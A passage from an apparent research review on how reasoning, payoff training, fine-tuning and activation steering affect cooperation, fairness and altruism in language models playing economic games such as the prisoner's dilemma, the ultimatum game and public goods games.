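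The drop in responder threshold from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1 is also doubtful. It was three points, which could be due to chance, and GPT-4o's own threshold differed by more than that between two prompts. Its average minimum acceptable offer was 10 points here, but $1 out of $100 in the study by Wang and colleagues.

### Reasoning while answering and training to reason

o1 differs from GPT-4o in at least two ways. It went through reasoning training, and it reasons at length before each answer. To isolate the second difference, Li and Shirado had an unchanged GPT-4o write out a set number of reasoning steps before it chose. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell by about 60 percent with five or six steps, and stood at 33 percent with 15. In another test, GPT-4o answered, received a request to reflect on its answer and consider the outcomes, and then answered again. This reduced cooperation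 by 58 percent.

Reasoning while answering can thus produce most of the drop without changing the model's weights. GPT-4o still tended to contribute when it answered directly. But the reasoning wasn't neutral. In one five-step example, the final step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the prompt didn't tell the model to maximize its own points. The request to reflect may also have suggested that the first answer was wrong.

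In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues report a more extreme case. When Llama 3.3 70B reasoned in writing and saw no history, it contributed in 3 percent of public goods rounds. Without written reasoning, it contributed in every round with no history and in nearly every round at all other history lengths, though this could again be a preference for the first label.

Other comparisons found almost no effect from switching reasoning on. In *Large language models converge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time with thinking off and 39.3 percent with it on. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5 and 26.5 percent. However, the models in this study usually wrote some visible reasoning even with thinking off, so it may have compared a little reasoning with a lot. If most of GPT-4o's drop comes from the first few steps of reasoning, further reasoning would add little.

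The same study found that DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more often than V3 (36.6 percent compared with 31.0 percent) and was more forgiving. After the other player defected, R1 cooperated 23 percent of the time and V3 only 9 percent. Li and Shirado found that V3 cooperated more than R1 in single decisions. Single-decision tests evidently can't predict how reasoning changes repeated play, just as they couldn't predict how the training stages in CoopShift changed it.

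None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training. Switching thinking on or off leaves the training fixed, and comparing GPT-4o with o1 changes both training and thinking. To isolate it, researchers would need to compare one model before and after reasoning training, with both versions answering immediately.

### Paying for sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model a choice that human groups have also faced. In each of 15 rounds, each copy joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions. It then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's project, and the total was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. In the sanctioning group, each member could spend up to 20 further tokens on sanctions. Each token spent either gave another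 member one token or took three away. A player earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and nobody used sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed or used sanctions.

The human figures come from an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, and the one for joining the sanctioning group is from its final rounds.

| Player | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
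|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
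| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The four non-reasoning models, Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and the two GPT-4o models, built and sustained cooperation. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini's contributions collapsed toward zero, and o3-mini at low and medium effort kept contributing about 10 tokens. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperation and defection, but the researchers could afford only one run of each.

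The title's claim that reasoning corrupts cooperation fits the comparison between groups of models better than the comparison within o3-mini. As o3-mini's reasoning effort increased, its average contribution rose at each step, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens. The result at the highest setting comes from a single run, but nothing in the trend suggests that more reasoning makes the same model contribute less.

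The reasoning models still punished. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group and contributed an average of 11.1 tokens, which should have earned each player about 46.6 tokens per round. Players actually earned 41.5. A reward only moves a token from one player to another, so punishment must have destroyed the missing five or so. Each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, so each player spent roughly 1.3 tokens per round on punishment. GPT-4o never punished and lost almost nothing to sanctions.

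All the models used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the reverse. Preferring rewards is sensible for the group, which loses nothing when one member rewards another, but it differs from how people enforced the norm. Successful groups may also have punished rarely only because there was little free riding to punish.

The models' stated reasons suggest that some of the cooperation may also come from a mistake about payoffs. Models that became more cooperative appealed to the common good far more often than models that became less cooperative. But in one example, Llama justified a full contribution partly by saying that it would raise Llama's own payoff. In a group of seven, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed, so this is a mistake unless others respond with rewards or higher contributions. A reasoning model that notices the mistake may contribute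 less without caring any less about the group.

Mixed groups give some evidence that reasoning models respond to how others behave. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of every combination, without telling them the number of rounds. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o initially cooperated 95 percent of the time and o1 20 percent. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, and overall cooperation settled below half. o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less. A player committed to free riding would not have raised its contributions, although o1 might also have been copying the majority.

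### Training on a model's own payoff

Reasoning training affects how models play games only as a side effect. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) instead trained small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families directly on game payoffs. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a game, and reinforcement learning made the model more likely to choose moves that led to more points for the copy that made them.

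In the prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the moves, all the models began above the 1 point per round that players earn when both always defect. As the models were trained for their own payoff, all their scores drifted down to that level, and they lost the tendency to cooperate that they had brought from earlier training.

The payoffs show why. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If the partner cooperates with probability q, then in a single round

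cooperating earns 3q, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more points, whatever q is. When q is 0.9, the gain is 1.9 points. In a repeated game, however, the partner may retaliate. If the player plans to cooperate next round, losing the partner's cooperation lowers the player's score by 3 points, or 2.7 after the researchers' discount of 10 percent per round. Over the two rounds, defecting earns more unless it lowers the partner's probability of cooperating by about 70 percentage points, and a partner that is merely friendly doesn't respond that strongly.

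The update also treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, although the partner is learning too. Consistent reciprocity would teach the partner to cooperate, but the update gives a move no credit for what the partner will learn from it. Each copy therefore learns to exploit the current version of the other, and soon both stop cooperating.

Piche and colleagues replaced this update with a version of Advantage Alignment, a method that three of them had earlier helped to develop for small neural networks. A move's "advantage" is how much better a player does from that round on than in comparable games. In simplified form, the new training signal for a move is

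own advantage + w × own recent advantages × partner's advantage

where w sets the strength of the added term. Suppose that a cooperative move has an advantage of −1 for the player and +2 for the partner, and that w is 1. If the player's recent advantages add up to 1, the signal is −1 + 2 = 1, and training encourages the move. If they add up to −1, the signal is −1 − 2 = −3, and training discourages it. The method contains no moral rule, but it favors helping a partner when things have gone well and withholding help when they have gone badly.

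With this method, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 2.96 of a possible 3 points in the prisoner's dilemma over three runs. Without the added term, it ended at 1.0. The trained model cooperated with cooperators. Against a player that always defected, it lost the first round and then defected too. It went back to cooperating when the other player did. When the researchers trained a new model to maximize its own payoff against this one, the new model learned to cooperate because exploitation no longer earned more points.

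Rewarding the players for their combined payoff was less successful. In a game where players divide ten coins, models trained this way earned about 50 points each per round with each other, nearly the maximum. Against greedy models, they earned 17.5 points while their opponents earned 50.6. The Advantage Alignment models earned 26.2 to 30.0 points against greedy opponents, but they also took somewhat more than their share from the unconditional cooperators.

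The coin game measures trust more than fairness. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and the players can learn who values the coins more only through messages. If both players claim all ten coins, each gets five. They earn the most together when the player who values the coins more takes them all, with the roles changing between rounds. A model that always insisted on an equal split would score no better than a greedy one.

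The method is also unreliable. In the coin game and in a related game without messages, two of eight runs still ended in greedy play. All three attempts with Olmo 3 7B broke down and produced malformed text.

These experiments are a harsh test of an inherited norm, because hardly anything held the models near their starting point. The penalty for moving away from the original model had a weight of 0.001 in the two splitting games and zero in the prisoner's dilemma. In the formula for preference tuning, a very small weight means that the trained model's behavior depends almost entirely on the reward. The results show that training a model on its own payoff can remove cooperation when developers leave that training unrestrained, but not how much cooperation would survive a stronger penalty or a mixture of game training and ordinary assistant training.

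### Newer reasoning models

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested whether the latest reasoning models free-ride too. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma that the prompt presented as an investment in a green or a blue project. Their partners followed a script. Generous partners always rewarded cooperation and were lenient about defection, while extortionate ones cooperated only enough to keep the model cooperating.

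The three models cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. They reciprocated strongly and did not collapse as o1-mini did. They differed most in the final round, when the partner could no longer retaliate. The table shows how often they and older models from the same developers cooperated with a generous partner in that round. People in the original experiment did so 52 percent of the time.

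| Developer | Older model | Newer reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 100% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Google | 73% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 61% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| OpenAI | 72% (GPT-4o) | 0% (GPT-5.2) |

GPT-5.2 often predicted that its partner would cooperate in the final round and defected anyway, so it was not defecting to avoid being exploited. It seems to have reciprocated only while doing so benefited it. Claude's final move could not benefit it in later rounds, so that move is better evidence of a reciprocity norm.

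The researchers also used a "harmony game", in which choosing green earns more whatever the partner does. A player who understands the payoffs should always choose green, whether out of kindness or self-interest. The older models chose it only about 60 percent of the time, often because they were matching the partner's choices. The newer models always chose it. With thinking effort at its minimum, they still chose green in every round but one, so the improvement doesn't depend mainly on long deliberation. None of six open-weight models chose green every time, although two were thinking models.

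The older models' mistakes weaken the case that reasoning destroyed something valuable. If a model often fails to cooperate when cooperation is in its own interest, its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may come as much from confusion or imitation as from a norm. Comparing the generations also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they differ in training data, size and safety training too. In addition, the researchers asked the newer models to explain every decision but tested the older ones mostly without explanations.

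Cooperation hasn't moved in a single direction across model generations either. In *Large language models converge*, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking off, cooperated 93 percent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 4.5 percent after a defection. The 2025 finding that reasoning models are poor cooperators therefore doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. But these newer results mostly concern repeated games, so they don't show whether current models still give less and punish less in single decisions.

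### Erased, overridden or solved

The drop in cooperation has at least three possible explanations. Training may have erased the norm, so that the model no longer tends to be fair under any conditions. Reasoning may override a norm that is still there, as when a person's first impulse is to give but they decide on reflection to keep the money. Or the model may treat the game as an exercise and give the textbook solution, which may not reflect how it would treat people outside one.

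Erasure is the most plausible explanation for the models trained on their own payoff, because training directly lowered their probability of cooperating. However, nobody has checked whether those models still share outside the games. Erasure can't explain the drop in GPT-4o, whose weights never changed. It also fits o1 poorly, because o1 still gave half in most dictator games and punished in 59 percent of trials as an onlooker.

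The prompts make the exercise explanation plausible, because Li and Shirado told the models they were taking part in a study and a game, and the points had no use. The harmony game results show that newer models work out the payoffs correctly, but the right move depends on the player's goal. Contributing is right for a player who wants the group to do well, and the prompt did not tell the models to prefer their own points. R1's extra punishment is also hard to explain as a textbook solution, because the textbook responder accepts the smallest positive offer.

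Some reasoning models also withhold help when giving it wouldn't reduce their own payoff. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote during a task with this property. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage", "bargaining position" and "negotiate" 373 times, even though the task had no market and no money. Maximizing payoff doesn't require withholding help in this situation. The model seems to have treated the task as a negotiation anyway, which is closer to an overriding habit than to a correct solution.

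A test that separates the explanations would use saved versions of one model from before and after reasoning training, and from before and after training on its own payoff. Each version would face the same choices with reasoning off and at several levels of effort, as de Melo and colleagues recommend. Half of the prompts would present a game with points. The other half would present an ordinary task with the same costs and benefits, such as dividing a bonus between two named colleagues or deciding whether to spend part of a budget on reporting a cheat. If the earlier version is fair in all conditions, the explanations predict different results for the later one:

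| Condition | Norm erased | Norm overridden by reasoning | Game solved as an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, reasoning off | Unfair | Fair | Fair only if the model needs reasoning to find the solution |
| Ordinary task, reasoning off | Unfair | Fair | Fair |
| Ordinary task, reasoning on | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |

The ordinary task with reasoning on is the most informative condition because only the exercise explanation predicts fairness there. Researchers would also need to randomize the order of the options and include a harmony version of each choice.

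## Whether retraining can install, reverse or erase a social preference

The training stages discussed so far mostly change how models share as a side effect. Researchers can also deliberately train a model to replace one social preference with another, which tests how resistant the first is to change. If a few hundred examples make a generous model selfish, its generosity was easy to override. A return to generosity after unrelated training would show that the examples had suppressed the preference without erasing it.

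### Training on a utility function

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, turned GPT-4o into two new kinds of player by fine-tuning it on calculated answers. Centaur learned from records of what people did, but these examples came from formulas. Lu and colleagues built on work by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, who had explored fine-tuning models toward cooperative moral behavior. The "rational" player maximizes its own expected points. The "moral" player follows the Kantian idea of acting as one would want everyone to act, and maximizes

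(1 − k) × own points against the expected opponent + k × own points against a copy of itself

where k is 0.5.

All the examples used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The formulas include beliefs about how often the opponent will cooperate, which the researchers took from a human experiment. They assumed that 33 percent of first movers cooperate, and that 28 percent of second movers cooperate if the first mover cooperated and 11 percent if the first mover defected.

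In one example, T is 90, R is 81, P is 38 and S is 34. A rational first mover expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting, so it cooperates. A rational second mover always defects, because it gets 90 instead of 81 if the first mover cooperated and 38 instead of 34 if the first mover defected. The moral formula favors returning cooperation. If the player is equally likely to move first or second, returning cooperation lowers its average score against the expected opponent by about 1.5 points. But it raises the average against a copy of itself from 62 to 81, because both copies then get 81 instead of one getting 90 and the other 34.

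Lu and colleagues wrote 400 such examples for each player, with the full calculation in every answer. They tested the players in 50 sessions, with six payoff settings for each of three games. In the ultimatum game, the proposer chose between an equal split of 100 points and one fixed unequal split, which ranged from 60:40 to 85:15 across the six settings. If the responder refused, each player got 10 points.

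| Player | Returned cooperation | Returned trust | Offered an equal split | Accepted the unequal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 33% | 51% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 95% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4o told to be selfish | 100% | 97% | 85% | 95% |
| GPT-4o tuned to be selfish | 0% | 55% | 100% | 56% |
| GPT-4o tuned to be moral | 89% | 88% | 100% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 0% | 2% | 100% |

Fine-tuning completely stopped GPT-4o from returning cooperation in the game it was trained on, but an instruction to be selfish did not. Persona prompts had much larger effects in the trust game studies described earlier, so this instruction may have been unusually weak.

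The selfish preference carried over only partly to games outside training. A player who cares only about points never returns trust and accepts all of these splits, since even the worst gives 15 points and refusing gives 10. The tuned player returned trust more than half the time and refused almost half of the unequal splits. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which the researchers did not retrain, came much closer to purely selfish play. The tuned players may have fallen short partly because the tests limited answers to 20 characters, so they could not write out the calculations they had practiced.

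The refusals are odd because refusing is not the best choice under either formula. The selfish player accepted a 70:30 split 96 percent of the time but a 75:25 split only 24 percent of the time, although it gave up 15 points by refusing the second. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this pattern implies that a, the dislike of being behind, is between 0.3 and 0.5. Before tuning, GPT-4o often refused only the 85:15 split. Training for selfishness therefore made the model refuse more often, even when it lost points by doing so. The training may have strengthened an existing resistance, or the model may have misapplied a comparison it had learned in the other game.

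Lu and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each player's choices. The dislike of being ahead, b, fell from 0.61 in GPT-4o to 0.22 in the selfish player, close to the human value of 0.24 but well above the target of 0. These estimates are rough. The selfish player's a came out at −0.03, which doesn't fit its refusals. GPT-4o's a is 0.04 in this study but 0.18 in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, a policy proposal by three of the same researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu.

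The training also affected behavior in a very different setting, where two copies of a model repeatedly set prices for competing products. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, GPT-4o's prices averaged 1.84, the selfish player's 1.73 and the moral player's 1.64. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. GPT-4o was the most cooperative of the three in the prisoner's dilemma but charged customers the most, so cooperation between players isn't always fair to everyone else. The price comparison rests on only three runs per pair.

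### Why the selfish player still offered half

The selfish player's equal splits could come from its beliefs about the responder, from GPT-4o's old norm or from a quirk of the training data. Its stated beliefs are enough to justify the offers. An equal split earns the proposer 50 points for certain. If the responder accepts a 75:25 split with probability q, the offer earns the proposer 75q + 10(1 − q) points on average, which is more than 50 only if q is above about 62 percent. The selfish player put q at 33 percent. In all six settings, its stated belief was too low for the unequal split to earn more on average.

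These beliefs were badly wrong, since people accepted the 75:25 split 90 percent of the time. They probably came from the training examples, which always used 28 percent as the share of second movers who return cooperation. In a variant without cues about the player's identity, the selfish player's predicted acceptance rate was between 27 and 36 percent for every split. The 28 percent figure seems to have carried over from the prisoner's dilemma to a game where it doesn't apply.

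But the selfish player always cooperated as first mover in the prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting would have earned it more in all six settings, given its own stated beliefs. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many cases where cooperating first was the best move. The player wrote its choices as a string of ones and zeros, starting with its first move. If the ultimatum prompts coded the equal split as 1, as the study's notation suggests, the player may simply have learned to start every answer with a 1.

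The moral player gives better evidence that something other than beliefs affected the offers. In the variant without identity cues, it predicted that 71 to 86 percent of responders would accept, which made the unequal split more profitable in every setting. The moral part of its formula did not favor equality either, because two copies that accept each other's unequal splits also average 50 points. It still offered half every time. Either the old norm or the habit of starting with a 1 could explain this. GPT-4o made equal offers 96 percent of the time before tuning, which fits both explanations. Researchers could tell them apart by reversing the codes and adding training examples in which the first move should be a 0.

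Lu and colleagues did not train either player further, so their study doesn't show whether the new behavior would last or whether GPT-4o's old behavior would return, as elasticity predicts.

### Replacing an earlier preference

The most systematic evidence on replacing a preference concerns survey opinions, not choices in games. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, 2026) selected questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

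Three base models went through five training paths. All five began with instruction tuning, and one ended there. The others added direct preference optimization (DPO), group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

Before tuning, the base models chose the first listed answer on about 95 percent or more of the questions, so they had no measurable opinions. The preferences in this study therefore came from the first round of tuning. A norm that a model learned from large amounts of pretraining text might be harder to remove.

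On questions the training covered, all five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data. On questions that divide the parties, Llama 3.1 8B's answers were on average 12 percentage points further from an even balance than its training data. The exaggeration mostly disappeared when models reasoned before answering. If the same holds for bargaining, training on mostly fair examples could produce a model that is fair more often than its data.

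To test how hard a preference is to remove, Liu and colleagues trained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent. They then varied the data in the final stage of each training path.

- A second round of instruction tuning restored balance in every version when 40 to 60 percent of its answers were Democratic.
- DPO on balanced data left the versions close to where they had started. The stronger the earlier preference, the more opposing answers it took to restore balance.
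- On paths that included GRPO, no mixture restored balance in some of the versions. The paths with both DPO and GRPO kept the most of the earlier preference.

The last result is partly due to the experimental design. On the longer paths, the middle stage also used the original mixture, so the model was trained a second time toward the earlier preference before the final stage, which was meant to remove it.

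The training objectives explain much of the difference between methods. Instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce the proportions in its data, whatever it did before. In preference tuning, the ideal solution also depends on the model's starting odds: tuned odds = starting odds × (rater odds)^(1/t). Balanced data make the rater odds 1, so the starting odds don't change. If a model favors one side 99 to 1 and t is 0.1, the value in this study, restoring balance takes data in which 61 percent of the answers favor the other side.

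GRPO has a different limitation, because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question. If a model gives the opposing answer 1 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of these groups of eight will include it. In the rest, all the answers earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. Similarly, reward training could hardly teach a model that always offers $5 to offer $2, unless the model first saw examples of lower offers.

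Instruction tuning's advantage may also come partly from larger changes to the weights, because its learning rate was 40 times that of the other two methods.

### Traces of the earlier preference

Two models can give the same answers now and still differ because of what they learned earlier. Liu and colleagues tested this by trying to make Llama 3.1 8B switch sides in several ways. They prompted it to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer, scaled down the weight changes from the final training stage, and fine-tuned it on the other side's answers. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of the model's preferred answers that switched to the other side.

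| First preference → final preference | Prompt | Final stage scaled down | Fine-tuning after two stages | Fine-tuning after three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral → Democratic | 39% | 13% | 29% | 41% |
| Democratic → Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% | 28% |
| Republican → Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% | 83% |
| Neutral → Republican | 10% | 11% | 36% | 44% |
| Republican → Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
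| Democratic → Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% | 62% |

The first two columns show two-stage paths. Models that began neutral gave in to the prompt most often. Models whose preference had been reversed by later training almost never gave in, so their new preference looks secure when tested with prompts, but they were the most likely to switch back when the researchers scaled down the final stage. This is partly a result of the test's design, since weakening the stage that reversed a preference exposes the earlier one.

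Fine-tuning gives better evidence that an earlier preference leaves a trace. After three stages, models that had gone from Republican to Democratic changed 83 percent of their answers, compared with 28 percent for models that had been Democratic throughout. The choice of method in the later stages explained little of the variation in these rates. The difference agrees with the finding by Huang and colleagues that models quickly relearn a behavior that later training had removed. An even balance after retraining therefore doesn't show that the earlier preference is gone.

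A preference can also spread from one model to another without any relevant examples in the training data. Liu and colleagues had opinionated versions of Llama answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models moved toward their teacher's opinions in every condition, even when the teacher was from a different model family. A model might likewise acquire a tendency to share from an assistant's answers to mathematics problems, and a search of its training data for examples of sharing would find none.

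### Defaults and the ability to act otherwise

Retraining can change what a model does by default, and can also make it less able to act differently when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call the first effect default collapse and the second a loss of steerability. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values. They trained models toward one side, then tested them on new questions in three ways: asking neutrally, telling the model to follow each side in turn, and asking which answer fits a description of each side.

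| Llama 3.1 | Chose the trained side by default | Followed both sides on request | Recognized both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After instruction tuning toward one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The last row comes from a repair that trained the collapsed models only to recognize which answer fits which side. After a small number of updates, the models could again follow either side, and they mostly kept their new default. The first round of training had evidently not erased what they had learned about the other side. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the repair may partly have taught the models a closely related task.

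Answers in the models' own words also suggest that they kept much of their ability to express the other side's view. Late in training, the models chose the trained side on nearly every multiple-choice question, even when told to do the opposite. When the researchers removed the options and asked for the other side's view, the models still leaned toward it, averaging 4.9 on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the request. The untrained model scored 6.3 across both sides. The training had used only multiple-choice questions, so it affected that format most.

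A model can have a strong default and still be flexible. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini almost always chose the trained side by default, however strong the tuning. It could still follow both sides on more than 80 percent of questions when t was 2, but on less than 25 percent when t was 0.05.

The link between recognition and steerability is less clear in a smaller replication with political survey questions. Training toward one side lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent while recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent.

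These results make the persona tests of fairness harder to interpret. The greedy characters in the games by Yadav and colleagues may have demanded less than expected because a fairness norm resisted the instruction, or because post-training had made the models worse at playing such characters. It would help to ask the same models which of several offers a greedy player would make. A model that picks the right offer but won't make it when playing a greedy character has something like a norm.

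Developers may also want to keep some variety in a model's defaults. Dierking and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps the mix of views a model expresses close to a chosen target. In the ideal solution, the odds between two views are a weighted geometric mean of the target odds and the odds under ordinary preference tuning. If ordinary tuning would produce 99 fair offers for every selfish one and the target is one to one, equal weights give odds of the square root of 99, or about ten to one. A first version of the method moved Llama 3 8B closer to its target in two settings, neither of which involved dividing money.

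### The missing test of a fairness norm

None of these studies removes a fairness norm from a model and then checks whether it comes back. If offers respond to training the way opinions do, instruction tuning should replace them most easily, DPO should leave more of the old behavior, and GRPO should work poorly when the model never makes the new offer on its own. Any of the three methods could leave a trace that makes the old offers easier to relearn.

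An experiment could start with a model that usually offers half and refuses very low offers. Researchers would train copies of it, each with a different method, to keep nearly everything and accept any offer. They would then train every copy on ordinary instructions that never mention sharing. If the selfish training had only hidden the norm, the copies' offers and the lowest offers they accept should drift back toward the original model's levels.

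A control would show whether the equal split is special. Another copy of the model would first learn an arbitrary rule, such as always offering $7 out of $10, and then go through the same selfish and ordinary training. If its offers returned to $7, models would just be reverting to whatever they did before the selfish training. If they returned to half, the norm would come from earlier training, either pretraining or the developer's own post-training. Repeating the experiment on a base model tuned only on instructions unrelated to sharing would rule out the developer's post-training as the source.

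Researchers should also count how many fair examples each selfish copy needs before it offers half again, and compare that with the number needed by a model that never had the norm. As in the tests proposed earlier, they would need to vary the order and coding of the options and include ordinary tasks as well as games.

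## What a tuned model's internal activations show about altruism and fairness

Retraining experiments detect an earlier preference indirectly, by measuring how easily it returns. Researchers can also look for a norm in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a prompt and writes an answer. A norm that no longer shows in a model's choices might still be detectable there.

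Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations after each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In base Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the probability of cooperating passed 60 percent by layer 13, peaked near 99 percent and stayed high to the end. In the instruction-tuned version, it rose sharply in the late layers to 95 percent, before the last layer cut it to 39 percent. With the earlier set of prompts, which also produced the base model's figures, the tuned model peaked at about 80 percent. The tuned model evidently still computes a tendency to cooperate and then overrides it. But the late rise depended on the word "Cooperate", as did much of the larger models' cooperation.

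### Computing and adding a steering vector

A steering vector is the difference between two sets of activations. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) when the model gave generous answers and (1, 2) when it gave selfish ones. Subtracting the selfish average from the generous one gives the vector (2, −1). To steer a later answer, researchers add a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations while the model runs, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. Adding half of the vector turns (2, 2) into (3, 1.5), and adding a negative multiple pushes the model toward selfishness.

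In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a vector for altruism in Qwen2.5 7B. They had another model write 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each dilemma under ten different prompt prefixes, five encouraging altruism and five encouraging self-interest. A GPT model rated the answers, and Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 out of 100 and the other scored lower. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired answers to get the vector, which they added at layer 20 of 28.

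Without steering, the model gave away $15 of $100 in the dictator game. With positive steering, it gave as much as $55. Negative steering had a much smaller effect. Weak negative steering made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger negative steering raised its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games.

This asymmetry arises partly because a model that gives $15 can lower its gift by only $15 but raise it by $85. That doesn't explain why strong negative steering raised offers. The model's answers became less coherent at high strengths in either direction, and its choices sometimes contradicted its stated reasoning, so strong steering may have raised offers by disrupting the model. Sun and Zhang suggest two other explanations. The model may be selfish by default, since its activations without a prefix resembled those with a selfish one. Or altruism and selfishness may not be opposites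 along a single direction, in which case subtracting altruism wouldn't produce selfishness.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos offer a third explanation, that positive steering amplifies a process already under way while negative steering can only suppress it. Their results don't fit this explanation well. In their Llama model, negative steering at strength 5 lowered the probability of cooperating from 39 percent to less than 1 percent, while positive steering at the same strength raised it only to 51 percent.

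As Sun and Zhang increased the strength of their forgiveness vector, the GPT model rated the answers as more forgiving, but the steered model's choices in the trust, punishment and partner-choice games became less forgiving. A researcher who read only the steered model's explanations would have concluded that the vector worked. After a betrayal in the trust game, for example, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence but cautiously sent about $30.

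Sun and Zhang also built a separate vector for expecting altruism from others. It had a larger effect than the original altruism vector on the model's predictions of what another player would give. Playing and predicting therefore seem to rely on partly different representations, so a study of one may miss changes in the other.

### The features behind a gift

A steering vector combines everything that differs between two sets of answers. A sparse autoencoder can separate these differences. It is a second, smaller network that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, is active on only some text, and researchers can often tell what activates it.

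Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, applied this method to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They ran the same dictator prompt twice, changing one word so that the model was either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker".
2. They looked for features that pointed along the resulting difference in activations, and kept those that did so consistently in eight other versions of the prompt. They selected the strongest 2,048 of about 8.5 million features.
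3. They copied the values of these features from one version of the prompt into the other, to test whether the features affect the gift.
4. They combined 655 of the features into a steering vector and added it under a neutral prompt.

The model gave away 46.4 percent with the neutral prompt, 49.1 percent when told to be generous and 22.1 percent when told to be selfish. Its default was close to its generous behavior, the opposite of what Sun and Zhang saw in Qwen. How strongly a model responds in each direction may depend mainly on its default.

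Copying feature values from the selfish prompt into the generous one reduced the gift. Most of the effect came from the features that were relatively more active on reasoning problems than on quick judgments. Changing these alone lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Changing the same number of random features from outside the 655 lowered it by 0.6 points.

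Most of the features that promote words such as "split" and "equal" belonged to this reasoning group. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness in the model may depend more on deliberation than on automatic responses. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that GPT-4o cooperates less after writing out its reasoning. The features may have fallen in this group partly because the reasoning problems included school mathematics, where "split" and "equal" are ordinary words for division.

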